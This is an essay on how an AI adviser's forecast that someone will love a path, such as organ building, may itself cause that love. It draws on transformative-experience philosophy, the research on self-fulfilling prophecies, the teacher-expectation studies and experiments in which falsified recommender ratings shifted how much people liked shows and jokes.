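# When an adviser's forecast causes the preference it predicts

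## The forecast, the choice and the question

People often take up a way of life partly because someone told them they would come to love it. A teacher may say this about a subject, a parent may say it about a profession, and an AI system may say it to anyone who asks what to do next. Such a statement is a *forecast of endorsement*, a prediction that a person will endorse a path if she takes it. *Endorsement* is her considered judgement, after living the path, that she is glad to be on it. A forecast of rain doesn't affect whether it rains, but a forecast of endorsement usually goes straight to the person it is about, and hearing it may change how she later judges the path.

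Ana, a hypothetical person, asks an AI adviser what to do with the coming years. The adviser tells her that she will love building pipe organs. Ana has never worked in an organ workshop. She tries to picture the life but cannot tell whether she would love it or merely put up with it. She takes an apprenticeship, largely on the adviser's word. Five years later, she thinks it over soberly and concludes that she is glad to be there. She loves the work, so the forecast was true.

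### Why such a forecast is attractive

The philosopher L. A. Paul gave Ana's difficulty its current name in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019), a summary of the book, defines a transformative experience as one that teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it, namely what the experience is like, and through this changes some of her core preferences and the kind of person she is. Some experiences teach without changing the person in this way. *The Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014), a talk, gives the example of durian, a fruit that some people find repulsive and others call ambrosia. Nobody knows how it will taste to them until they try it, but tasting it leaves a person's core preferences much as they were. Having a first child, on Paul's account, both teaches and changes a person. Her other candidates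 include going to college, joining the military, becoming a lawyer and emigrating, so five years spent learning a craft could well qualify too.

In the standard theory of rational choice, the chooser multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the option with the highest total. The probabilities normally account for the chooser's uncertainty. Paul argued in the talk that in a transformative choice, a person might know all the probabilities and still lack the values. Ana can find out how many apprentices finish their training and what they earn, but she still can't assign a value to what it would be like, for her, to spend her days adjusting the sound of pipes.

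Her present preferences are also a poor guide because, if the workshop changes what she cares about, she will live the life she chooses with different preferences. Paul's example is a contentedly childless person who doesn't want children. According to all the research and all her friends, she would rate life as a parent far above her present one once she had a child. She should stay childless by her current preferences but have the child by those she would acquire.

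A forecast of endorsement seems to repair both defects. It supplies a value that Ana cannot get from imagination, and it bases that value on the preferences she will have rather than on those she may be about to lose. Paul's best-known thought experiment contains such a forecast. Dracula offers someone a single chance to become a vampire, and no human can know what that is like. A friend who has already accepted the offer tells her that he knows her well and is sure she will be "very happy too".

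In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) grants that expert advice solves the problem of the missing value, because it gives people information they cannot get for themselves. But she thinks it does not help them understand the option. Telling a man who has been blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour if he gains his sight does not teach him what seeing green is like. Likewise, the adviser has told Ana how she will judge the life, but she understands the life itself no better than before.

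Some philosophers think that Paul exaggerates the obscurity. Chang's *Transformative Choices* (2015) holds that people can know in advance what all but a very few experiences are like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects several similar replies. Someone who helped to raise a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood, and someone who has eaten red and green grapes can make a fair guess about a yellow one. Ana, likewise, may have done some joinery and sung in a choir. These replies seem right for a craft, more so than for gaining a new sense. But the forecast can still influence Ana greatly even if she can know something about the experience in advance. She need only be very unsure and believe that the adviser is less so.

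Another reply comes closer to Ana's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks into it has a good experience, but nobody can describe the experience afterwards. That record alone seems to make looking perfectly rational. Paul answers that a person who looks for this reason is not choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like, and that in such a personal choice she should assign the values herself. The box also differs from the workshop because Ana might enjoy the workshop as a result of what she has heard about it, while nothing in the story of the box suggests that people enjoy the contents *because* they have heard that everyone does.

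### Three explanations of one true forecast

The adviser may have detected a fit that already existed. Something about Ana, perhaps a good ear and patience with slow handwork, would have led her to love organ building if she took it up, whatever anyone told her beforehand. This fit need not have been a desire she already had. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, ask whether people facing such decisions have any preferences to base them on. Ana may have had no preference about organ building, and the adviser could still have been right that she would form one.

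Hearing the forecast may instead have caused Ana to love the work. On this account, because she expected to love it, she put up with the dull months, worked longer hours, and treated good afternoons as typical and bad ones as exceptions. If she had heard nothing, she would have found the work tolerable and eventually left. In that case, the forecast would be a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that comes true because of how it was used.

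Both may have happened, if Ana already leaned towards the work but would have lost interest without the forecast's encouragement. Across an adviser's many clients, "both" can also mean that some would have loved the path anyway and others love it only because the adviser said they would.

Five years on, Ana's sincere report that she loves the work fits all three. Asking her how she came to love it will not settle the matter, for a reason Paul and Healy give in *Transformative Treatments* when discussing a related problem. They imagine psychologists who randomly assign students to an introductory economics course or a control group. Many of those who take the course become more selfish and say they now see their earlier decisions as irrational. The course may have replaced their preferences, or it may have given them the tools to act on preferences they already had, by removing something that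 had held those preferences back. The measurements would be the same either way. The students' testimony does not settle the question either, since a student who insists that the course opened her eyes may have been educated or indoctrinated. Similarly, Ana might say that the adviser saw something in her, with equal conviction whether or not there had been anything to see.

Paul and Healy conclude that even a perfectly randomised experiment could not separate their two accounts. Ana's case is easier in one respect, because asking whether she would have loved organ building without the forecast is asking only whether her preference depended on the forecast. Comparing people who heard a forecast with similar people who did not can answer that, at least on average. Deciding whether the course revealed or replaced a preference would require knowing how the change worked.

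### The silent rate and the announced rate

The *silent rate* is the probability that Ana would endorse the path if she took it without hearing the forecast. The *announced rate* is the probability that she endorses the path if she takes it after hearing the forecast. The *announcement effect* is the announced rate minus the silent rate.

Suppose Ana's silent rate is 50% and her announced rate is 90%, so the announcement effect is 40 percentage points. These are round numbers invented for the example. They mean that out of a hundred people like Ana who went into the workshop, about fifty would end up glad of it if they had heard no forecast, and about ninety would if they had heard it first. Both fit and announcement contribute in this case. The other two explanations, in their pure form, give the same announced rate but a different silent rate.

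| Explanation of the true forecast | Silent rate | Announced rate | Announcement effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fit that was there already | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| The announcement produced the love | 0% | 90% | 90 points |
| Both (Ana's case) | 50% | 90% | 40 points |

In every row, an adviser who makes this forecast to a hundred people who then take the path will be right about ninety times. The rows differ in the silent rate, and once the adviser has spoken to Ana, nobody can observe what she would have done if the adviser had said nothing. Paul and Healy describe the general problem that researchers never see the same individual both with and without a treatment, which statisticians call the fundamental identification problem. Researchers instead compare groups and report averages, so a silent rate for Ana is an estimate drawn from people who resemble her.

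Both rates assume that Ana enters the workshop. The announcement effect is how hearing the forecast affects her eventual judgement, given that she enters. A forecast can also influence whether she enters, but that influence is not part of the effect.

For the same reason, the silent rate is not the share of existing organ builders who are happy in their work. Most of them presumably wanted to build organs and went looking for a place, while Ana did not. Paul and Healy point to the same confusion about marriage, since married people might be happier because they married or because happier people are more likely to marry. Sarah Moss's work on probabilistic knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, shows the problem with using a figure from the wrong group. Suppose half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline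 an epidural do. A woman who may decline one cannot assume that her own chance is a half. In Ana's case, hearing the forecast may itself move her from one group into another.

Five years of organ building may change what Ana cares about even if nobody ever predicts that she will like it, so the silent rate may already reflect a change in her preferences. Paul's worry about changing preferences therefore applies in full even when the announcement effect is zero. When the effect is positive, the adviser's words also influence her, in addition to whatever the workshop does.

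### Two questions about Ana

The accurate forecast may be evidence that the path is good for Ana, since she is glad on reflection and after long acquaintance with it, and few people could better judge how her life is going. Paul gives a reason for caution in her reply to critics. If having the experience is what makes a person happy that she had it, there is no independent way to evaluate whether it was right for her. Even if everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seemed content afterwards, and experts correctly predicted the same for the next patient, nobody would count that as a good reason for the operation.

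Paul and Sunstein (2025) raise a different doubt in *As Judged by Themselves*. One way to evaluate a legal intervention in people's lives is to ask whether it leaves them better off in their own judgment. Paul and Sunstein argue that this test may fail to single out one option for transformative choices, because people might be happy with their choice either way. If the adviser had named nursing, Ana might now be a devoted nurse. An announcement effect makes both doubts more pressing, because the forecast then causes part of the gladness that seems to confirm it.

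The other question is whether the adviser has informed Ana or shaped her. *Shaping* means changing what a person wants or values, whether or not anyone intends it. If the fit was there already, the adviser told her a fact about herself that she could not have found by introspection. If the announcement produced the love, there was no such fact, and the adviser changed her while appearing only to describe her. With a silent rate of 50% and an announced rate of 90%, it may have done some of each. People care about the difference even when the result looks the same. Paul and Healy observe that we would view a student we believed had been indoctrinated quite differently from one whose good education had helped her express her own views.

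Whether an adviser influenced a client is a separate question from whether the resulting life is good for that client. An adviser could steer Ana into a life that is very good for her. It could also correctly tell another client, without influencing him, that he would be perfectly content after a lobotomy, even though the lobotomy would be bad for him.

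## What makes a prediction self-fulfilling

The sociologist Robert K. Merton introduced the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with a story about an invented bank. In 1932, the Last National Bank is sound. One Wednesday, factory workers queue at the tellers' windows, although their payday is Saturday, because they have heard a rumour that the bank is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, the queues alarm more depositors, and within two days the bank becomes insolvent. If nobody had believed the rumour, the bank would have survived for years.

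Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way, which then makes the false idea come true. He thought this peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. He also worried that people would treat the outcome as proof that the original idea was true, and he called the result a "reign of error". For example, someone who spread a false rumour that a bank was insolvent could cite the bank's later failure as proof that he had been right.

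Merton applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and of many jobs, thousands of Black workers took work from employers whose workers were on strike. Merton observed that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where unions later admitted Black workers. This is better evidence than the story of the bank because it includes what happened once unions stopped acting on the belief.

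Real bank runs fit Merton's parable less well. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) reviews statistical studies of American banks, including those caught in the Chicago panic of 1932, where the parable is set. Runs forced some sound banks to suspend withdrawals temporarily, but there is little evidence that they often destroyed solvent banks. The banks that failed already differed from the survivors before the panic, so many depositors seem to have been right to worry. Ana's adviser may likewise have correctly predicted a preference she would have formed without the forecast.

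### Why the belief need not be false

Merton's definition does not fit Ana's case easily. The rumour was about the bank's condition at the time, so it was false when it began. The adviser's forecast was about how Ana would judge her life after following the path, and it is hard to find anything about her when the adviser made it that made it false.

Biggs describes a similar difficulty with police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. It is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" peaceable beforehand, but easier to say that people would have gone home if the police had held off. Biggs therefore requires only that the belief be false *or arbitrary*, where "arbitrary" means that a different belief would have created a different reality. The forecast about organs was arbitrary in this sense if Ana would have become equally devoted to nursing had the adviser predicted that instead.

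King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, drop the falsity condition. They count a prediction as self-fulfilling if it came true because of how someone used it, whether or not it started out false and even if the outcome would have happened without it. They compare this to a careless bonfire that causes a forest fire just before lightning would have started one.

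Biggs's definition is useful for asking whether Ana would have ended up elsewhere if the adviser had told her something else. King and Mertens are concerned with what actually brought her to love the work, and on their view even a forecast that was bound to come true may have been the cause. Their definition seems the better starting point here, because an adviser can be right about a person's aptitude and still influence how she comes to feel.

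### From the forecast to the outcome

King and Mertens break the process into four elements. One is that someone must treat the prediction as credible, meaning they rely on it as information. People may do this because the evidence is good, but also because the predictor has a high reputation, because they like the prediction, because others rely on it, or because they need some prediction and this one is available. Several of these reasons apply to Ana. She could not picture the life, so she would have welcomed almost any forecast, and this one was pleasant to hear.

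Someone must then use the prediction, or "employ" it, in King and Mertens's word. They can do this by taking a visible step or merely by coming to expect the outcome. Ana does both when she signs up for the apprenticeship and arrives at the workshop expecting to love it.

A forecast of endorsement is conditional on taking the path, so signing up only meets the condition. The forecast fulfils itself only if hearing it also affects how Ana's years in the workshop turn out or how she judges them. If the adviser had instead said flatly that Ana would one day love building organs, signing up would already have helped to make that true, since people seldom love daily work they have never done. Almost any career advice that turned out well would then be self-fulfilling, even advice that merely reported a perfect fit.

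A prediction can be self-fulfilling only if something in the situation is sensitive to its use. King and Mertens speak of a sensitive *system* because the influence may be indirect. Ana may practise longer because she expects the practice to pay off. Or she may tell the workshop master what the adviser said, and he may start giving her the more interesting jobs.

Finally, the predicted outcome must occur because of that influence. A forecast can change things without fulfilling itself. If police send more officers to a district where a computer has predicted crime, offenders may go elsewhere, making the prediction self-defeating. Ana's forecast could also have been self-defeating if it had raised her hopes so high that an ordinary apprenticeship disappointed her.

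### Whether she would have loved it anyway

King and Mertens call a prophecy *transformative* when the outcome would not have happened without it. They mean only that the prediction changed the outcome, not what Paul means by the word. The forecast Ana heard was transformative if she would never have come to love the work had she entered the same workshop without hearing it.

An *operative* prophecy causes an outcome that would have happened anyway for another reason. Perhaps Ana came to love the work because the adviser's forecast helped her persist through a tedious first winter. Without it, she might have wavered until spring, but she would still have come to love the work once she heard the first instrument she had helped to finish.

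A *self-securing* prophecy would have ensured the outcome if necessary, but the outcome came about for other reasons. King and Mertens imagine a teacher who expects a pupil to succeed and is therefore inclined to mark her generously. The pupil's work is excellent by any standard, so the teacher's generosity doesn't affect her mark. Likewise, Ana may have been ready to excuse dull months but had none. King and Mertens do not count this as a genuine self-fulfilling prophecy, since the prediction did not cause the outcome.

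The silent and announced rates capture only part of this. With Ana's invented rates of 50% and 90%, the forecast was transformative for at least forty in every hundred people like her, and for as many as fifty if it also spoiled the work for ten who would otherwise have loved it. The other forty to fifty contented clients would have been contented without the forecast. For them, it may have been operative, self-securing or entirely idle, and the rates would be the same in each case.

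King and Mertens remark that it is often easier to tell that a prophecy fulfilled itself than whether it was transformative or operative, because the latter depends on what would have happened otherwise. That is plausible for a single case that someone has watched closely. When an adviser has thousands of clients, the second question may be easier to answer, since comparing groups can show how far the outcomes depended on the forecast but not how any one person came to love her work.

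### Loving the work or judging it more kindly

A prediction can come true because it changes the thing predicted, or because it changes how someone judges or measures that thing. King and Mertens call these *substantive* and *interpretive* sensitivity. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may give her harder exercises, so she learns more and earns a higher mark. Or he may teach her as before but mark her essays more charitably, which raises her mark without her learning anything extra.

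In predictive policing, the recorded crime rate may rise where a computer has predicted that it will be high, even though the extra patrols sent there ought to reduce crime. People there may be behaving as they always did, with more officers present to record their crimes.

The room for interpretation depends on the prediction's wording. "She will succeed" leaves a teacher plenty of latitude when he marks essays, whereas "She will answer at least forty of fifty multiple-choice questions correctly" leaves almost none. Judging a forecast of endorsement is close to marking an essay, except that Ana is both the pupil and the marker. The forecast may have changed her days in the workshop, so that she became more skilled and more absorbed. Or it may have left her days unchanged and led her to call the same mixture of boredom and satisfaction "love".

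Not everyone would call it a self-fulfilling prophecy when a teacher merely sees what he expected to see. Biggs insists that the person must really become what was predicted, and King and Mertens note that the psychologist Lee Jussim classes such cases as perceptual bias. Spitz (1999), in a history of the research on expectations, repeats a question Fiske asked about these effects in 1978: "do these effects change organisms or only data?"

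For endorsement, the question has no clear answer. Endorsement is a judgement, so a forecast that changes Ana's considered judgement has changed what it predicted. An inflated mark is different, because it misreports what a pupil knows and a better test would expose it. The forecast may not have changed much else. Finding out whether Ana's working life is also different would mean looking at matters that leave her less latitude, such as how often she stays late by choice or whether she turns down a better-paid job. Even then, her judgement and her working life may become hard to separate over five years, because a person who has decided that she loves her work will probably put more into it.

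### The school experiments

The best-known evidence comes from Rosenthal and Jacobson's *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), which describes an experiment at an elementary school they called Oak School. They told its teachers that a new test had identified children who were about to make unusual intellectual progress. It was an ordinary intelligence test with an impressive name, and the researchers had picked these children, about a fifth of the school, from a table of random numbers. Eight months later, all the children in the school took the test again.

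The 65 named children whose total scores could be compared gained 12.22 IQ points on average, and the 255 others gained 8.42. Chance alone would produce a 3.8-point advantage about twice in a hundred tries. But by Rosenthal and Jacobson's own figures, the advantage was very uneven across the school.

| Grade | Named children | Their gain (IQ points) | Gain of the others | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
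| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 12.0 | 15.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 10.7 | −0.7 |

Nearly all the evidence comes from nineteen children in the two youngest grades. Critics pointed out that very young children's scores on a written test depend heavily on whether they are willing to try the questions. The teachers also gave the final test themselves and could have coached the children they had been told about. If they did, the forecast would have changed those children's scores more than their abilities.

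Rosenthal repeated the experiment with Judy Evans in two middle-class schools in the Midwest and found no advantage in total IQ. On the reasoning part of the test, girls had benefited at Oak School, but boys benefited in the Midwest. Rosenthal and Jacobson reported this in a footnote and conceded that their results were "not universal". Claiborn (1969), in *Expectancy Effects in the Classroom*, tried the same deception in first-grade classrooms, where the original effect had been largest. After two months the named children had made no relative gains.

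Raudenbush (1984) found a pattern in these conflicting results by pooling eighteen experiments in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, or less than two points on most IQ scales, where one standard deviation is 15 points. But the experiments differed in how long the teachers had known their pupils before receiving the false information, and this accounted for more than half of the variation in the results.

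| Weeks teachers had known the pupils | Experiments | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 |
| More than 2 | 8 | −0.04 |

Claiborn's teachers had known their classes for about 24 weeks. In another experiment that gave teachers the test information late, 61% said afterwards that it had not led them to expect any improvement. Raudenbush's explanation is that people tend to dismiss information that conflicts with what they already know, and a teacher who has not met the class has no such knowledge. He also notes that researchers who reached teachers early tended to deceive them more thoroughly, for example by falsifying past grades, so timing may not fully explain the difference in results.

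Some critics doubt that teachers' expectations affect pupils' intelligence. Snow (1995) notes that early reviews found effects mostly on teachers' behaviour, some on pupils' behaviour and achievement, and none on IQ. On this view, expectations have less influence on outcomes that are further removed from the teacher.

In *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Jussim and Harber (2005) reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies do occur in classrooms but are typically small, and may be more likely to fade than to build up. Pupils from stigmatised groups may be an exception. Biggs cites an analysis of mathematics classes in Michigan in which expectations had modest effects overall but very large ones for African American pupils, whose predicted grade rose from C to B+ between a teacher's lowest and highest expectations. Jussim and Harber also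 think that teachers' expectations may predict results more because they are accurate than because they fulfil themselves.

The announcement effect of 40 percentage points invented for Ana looks very large beside these findings. Raudenbush's strongest result, from teachers who had not yet met their pupils, is equivalent to about 58% of the named children scoring above the median IQ, against 42% of the others, a difference of 16 points. The comparison is loose, because the researchers gave their forecast to the teachers and told the pupils nothing, while Ana hears hers directly. The school studies also measured test performance, which is probably harder to shift than a person's opinion of her own work. But the finding that a forecast has most influence where people know least does seem to apply in Ana's case too, since she knows herself well in general but not as an organ builder.

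### Forecasts people hear or make about themselves

Placebo treatment is closer to Ana's case, because the patient hears the forecast and the outcome is how she feels. Researchers measure the effect by comparing patients who receive an inert injection they believe is a painkiller with patients who receive nothing. They can also give everyone the real drug, but some patients covertly, through a drip already in place. The covert group's results are like the silent rate, because they show how patients feel after the drug without the announcement, and the silent rate describes the workshop without the forecast.

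Biggs reports a pooled placebo effect on pain of 0.27 standard deviations in ordinary clinical trials, where patients know they might be getting a placebo. The effect was 0.85 standard deviations in experiments where researchers told people they were receiving an effective painkiller. Biggs suspects that most experiments understate how far beliefs can fulfil themselves, because participants half expect to be tricked. A client who trusts her adviser does not expect a trick. But pain relief is a far simpler and briefer response than a judgement on years of work, so the size of the placebo effect is a poor guide to how much an adviser's forecast could change that judgement.

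Psychologists have also found, in several settings, that people who predict their own behaviour tend to act as they predicted, and differently from how they would otherwise have acted. They call this the self-prophecy effect or the question-behaviour effect, and Spangenberg and Greenwald reviewed the research on it in 1999. A question is enough to produce the effect, so an adviser that asked Ana whether she would stick with a hard first year might make her more likely to do so without forecasting anything itself. But the effect is on conduct, so Ana could turn up every morning, as she had predicted, and still not be glad to be there.

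### Why a fulfilled forecast hides its mistakes

King and Mertens think self-fulfilling prophecies are troubling even when the outcome is good. Typically someone has made what they call a *process mistake*, treating something as independent of their activities when those activities influence it. The teachers at Oak School treated a child's progress as a fact about the child that a test could reveal, when it may have depended partly on the teachers themselves. People who make this mistake get no warning that something is wrong when their prediction fulfils itself, as they would if it failed.

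King and Mertens illustrate this with police captains who receive daily predictions of where crime will be high. Nobody knows that a software fault has made the predictions practically random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places, where they record more crime, so the predictions seem accurate. Another captain uses the same predictions only to share out the difficult patrols fairly, without changing how many officers go to each place. At the end of the month her figures don't match the predictions, so she starts asking questions, which the first captain has no reason to do.

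Suppose a similar fault led the adviser to assign crafts to its clients at random. If people tend to love whatever craft they expect to love, most clients would be content when surveyed five years later. The developers would conclude that the adviser was working well, even though they had checked its forecasts against the outcomes, which is normally the responsible thing to do. If the effects were as small as those in most of the school experiments, many clients would be disappointed, which would reveal the fault. The danger King and Mertens describe therefore grows with the size of the announcement effect.

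A run of successful forecasts can also make the problem worse. The developers and new clients may trust the adviser more because its forecasts keep coming true. King and Mertens call this a *credibility feedback loop*. If the developers also train the adviser on reports from satisfied clients, it will learn from outcomes that its earlier forecasts helped to produce, which is an *outcome feedback loop*. In both cases, people treat the effects of past forecasts as independent evidence for new ones.

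It is also hard to find anyone who will answer for the outcome. Asked why Ana's life went this way, the developers can reply that their system only made a prediction, and Ana can reply that she only relied on it. Neither set out to make her love organ building. Usually nobody will even ask, since things turned out as expected. (Whether the adviser has wrongly shaped Ana is a further question, and the answer does not follow from the fact that nobody intended the result.)

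King and Mertens object to one possible remedy, telling everyone how the forecast works. They argue that once everyone involved accepts a statement only because accepting it will make it true, the statement becomes a means of producing the outcome and is no longer really a prediction. This seems too strict as a rule about forecasts in general, because a forecaster can openly allow for the announcement's effect when calculating the number to announce, and that number can still be wrong.

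The problem can also arise when nobody has misunderstood the situation. In *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, Mertens summarises a paper on medical prognosis that she wrote with King and two other colleagues. Chris is in a coma, and tests of his brain activity predict a "poor outcome", meaning death or a lasting disorder of consciousness. Because of this prognosis, his doctors withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and he dies. The prognosis has come true, but it would have done so even if Chris could have made a significant recovery.

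The doctors knew that they would act on the prognosis, and they did not want Chris to die. They may therefore have made no mistake in their process, but they still cannot tell when the test is wrong. Researchers normally assess a test by comparing its predictions with what later happened to the patients. Here a correct result and a false alarm both end in death, so the comparison cannot expose the false alarms. If the doctors trust the test more because it has never been shown wrong, they are treating a lack of feedback as evidence that the test is accurate.

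This is why Mertens insists that operative prophecies matter as well as transformative ones. If Chris would have died whatever the doctors did, the prophecy did not change whether he lived, and his case is far less tragic than the death of a patient who could have recovered. But the doctors cannot tell which kind of patient they had, and they learn equally little from either case.

King and Mertens acknowledge that a controlled study can show whether a prediction is self-fulfilling, if it includes a group for whom nobody acts on the prediction. In intensive care, that could mean keeping patients on life support when doctors believe it is against the patients' interests. An adviser's developers could run such a study more easily. They could withhold the forecast from some of the people who were going to enter the workshop anyway, and later compare how many in each group were glad they had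 entered.

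## Experiments in which a forecast of liking changed the liking

Psychologists and computer scientists have tested the effect of forecasts on liking with cartoons, television episodes, jokes, drinks and strangers on a dating site. They tell some people how much they will like something, tell others something different or nothing at all, and then find out how much everyone liked it. This is much easier to do when the experience lasts minutes instead of years. The results bear more directly on Ana's case than the school experiments do, because the person who hears the forecast also decides whether it came true.

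### Expecting to enjoy something

Much of the psychological work draws on the *affective expectation model*, which Wilson, Lisle, Kraft and Wetzel proposed in 1989. An affective expectation is a person's expectation of how something will make her feel. The model's central idea, as Geers and Lassiter describe it in *Affective expectations and information gain* (1999), is that people form their feelings about a thing with reference to what they expected to feel.

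Williams (2007), in *The Effects of Expectations on Perception*, explains why this might happen. Paying close attention takes effort, and people can rely on an expectation instead. Someone who expects a film to be awful may not examine its merits as carefully as she otherwise would, so she may not notice that it is quite good. Her opinion of the film then ends up closer to her expectation than it would have been if she had heard nothing. Psychologists call this *assimilation*.

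In the original experiments, researchers varied how funny undergraduates expected a set of cartoons to be and whether the cartoons were funny. Students judged the cartoons relatively quickly when they matched expectations, which fits the idea that the expectation had saved them some work. When the cartoons did not match, students sometimes still judged them as they had expected to. Williams lists similar findings for films, including one by Klaaren, Hodges and Wilson in 1994, and for many kinds of food and drink. Williams also lists a 1978 experiment in which Friedman and Dipple gave people identical cigarettes under different brand names. Men enjoyed them more under a masculine name, and women enjoyed them more under a feminine one.

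A raised expectation can also make someone like the cartoons less than she otherwise would have. The model predicts this effect, called *contrast*, if she notices that they are worse than she expected. Geers and Lassiter reported evidence of both assimilation and contrast. Contrast seems more likely when people look closely. *What You Expect is What You Get*, a paper on expectations in everyday life, credits Wilson and colleagues with finding it when people made fine-grained evaluations.

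Researchers had usually found assimilation when they created an expectation in words, for example with a label or an advertisement, and contrast when they created it by presenting other examples for comparison. In *Disconfirmed hedonic expectations produce perceptual contrast, not assimilation*, Zellner, Strickhouser and Tornow obtained both results with verbal labels alone, while keeping the size of the mismatch between expectation and experience the same. Which result occurred seemed to depend partly on how certain people were of what to expect. An adviser's verbal forecast will therefore not always move a person's liking towards what was predicted.

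Williams infers from the model that people's expectations will shape how they see unfamiliar or ambiguous things more often than familiar ones, because it takes more effort to see an unfamiliar thing as it is. In a later experiment by Geers and Lassiter, people who had already seen a film clip were less influenced by what the researchers led them to expect of it. Williams warns that such findings are not definitive, since people who can easily judge a thing may also have their own expectations of it. But if the pattern is real, a forecast should have its greatest direct influence on how Ana sees her early days in the organ workshop, when the work is least familiar, and less by the end of her five years.

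By the fifth year, the apprentice has examined the work far more closely than anyone examines a cartoon. If it were much duller than the adviser had promised, she would probably have noticed, and she might resent it more than an apprentice who had never expected to love it. The forecast could still have affected her indirectly, if her early enthusiasm kept her practising until she was good enough to find the work absorbing. An experiment on cartoons cannot detect this kind of influence, because effort does not make a cartoon funnier.

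### A recommender with falsified predictions

A recommender system predicts how much a person will like something from ratings that she and others have given to other things. Shops and film services often display the prediction as a number of stars. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, a 2011 workshop paper by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, describes three laboratory experiments in which they falsified such predictions.

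In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy, which none of them had seen, and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Most of them also saw a message with the rating that a recommender system had supposedly predicted they would give. The researchers had actually assigned these ratings, either 4.5 or 1.5, at random. Some viewers saw the message before the episode and some just after it. Others saw a weaker message beforehand, which described the system as in early development and its prediction as tentative.

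| What viewers read | Mean rating, message before viewing | Mean rating, message after viewing |
|---|---|---|
| The system thinks you would rate it 4.5 | 3.48 | 3.43 |
| The system thinks you would rate it 1.5 | 2.78 | 2.88 |
| Tentatively, 4.5 | 3.08 | not tried |
| Tentatively, 1.5 | 2.83 | not tried |

Viewers who read a confident forecast that they would give the episode 4.5 stars rated it 0.70 stars higher than those who read a confident forecast of 1.5. Adomavicius and colleagues put this difference at 0.71 standard deviations, a much larger effect than in most of the school experiments. Neither group's average rating was close to its forecast, though, and the group given the 4.5 forecast rated the episode a full star lower than that on average.

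The announcement effect in Ana's case also involves a different comparison, between hearing a forecast and hearing nothing. The 29 viewers who saw no message gave the episode an average of 3.22 stars. The high forecast raised the average by 0.26 stars, to 3.48, which chance could easily explain. The low forecast lowered it by 0.44, to 2.78, which chance explains less well. Most of the gap between the two forecast groups therefore came from the low forecast.

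One explanation is that the viewers stayed near a number they had just seen, which psychologists call *anchoring*. In a classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. Their estimates shifted towards the number on the wheel, although they could see it was random.

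If this were the only reason the television ratings moved, the system's reputation should not have mattered. But when viewers were told the system was tentative, the gap between the high and low groups shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant. Adomavicius and colleagues infer that viewers responded partly to how reliable they thought the system was. They may be right, but finding a significant gap in one pair of groups and not in the other doesn't show that the two gaps differ. Based on the reported averages and spreads, chance alone would produce a difference this large between the gaps about one time in five. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that Ana's trust in her adviser would increase the announcement effect, though that is a reasonable expectation.

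In the second experiment, 197 new participants rated shows they knew. A working recommender then predicted their ratings for shows they had not seen and picked one for each person to watch. Before watching, one group saw the real prediction, another saw it raised by 1.5 stars, and a third saw it lowered by 1.5 stars. A control group saw no prediction.

Because people watched different shows, the researchers compared each rating with the system's real prediction. On average, viewers who saw a raised prediction rated their show 0.40 stars above the real one, and those who saw a lowered prediction rated it 0.12 below. Viewers who saw the real prediction rated their show 0.13 above it, and those who saw no prediction rated it 0.14 above, so showing the real prediction made no detectable difference. This may be because the system recommended only shows with predictions between 2.5 and 3.5 stars,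 to keep the falsified numbers on the scale, and a forecast of moderate liking has little influence on how much people like a show.

A raised forecast again increased ratings by 0.26 stars compared with those people gave when they saw no number. The effect in each experiment was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Suppose half of people similar to Ana would endorse organ building if they heard no forecast, and their attitudes towards it follow a bell curve. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would raise the share to about 60%, an announcement effect of 10 percentage points. Reaching the 90% in the invented example would take a shift about five times as large.

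The third experiment used jokes, which are short enough for each person to judge many of them. Sixty-one people first rated 50 jokes so that the recommender could predict their ratings of others. They then rated 40 more, each shown with a predicted rating. Ten of these predictions were genuine, and the researchers had raised or lowered the other 30 by half a star, one star or one and a half stars.

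| Change to the displayed prediction (stars) | Average rating minus real prediction (stars) |
|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.53 |
| −1.0 | −0.41 |
| −0.5 | −0.23 |
| 0 | −0.20 |
| +0.5 | 0.07 |
| +1.0 | 0.28 |
| +1.5 | 0.53 |

On average, ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for every star of falsification, which also made the false predictions look more accurate than they were. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), a journal version of the research, describes the effect as continuous and linear. Within the range tested, people neither ignored small errors nor stopped believing the system when the errors were large. People may not notice an error of one and a half stars about a joke, so the contrast that the affective expectation model predicts might appear only with larger falsifications.

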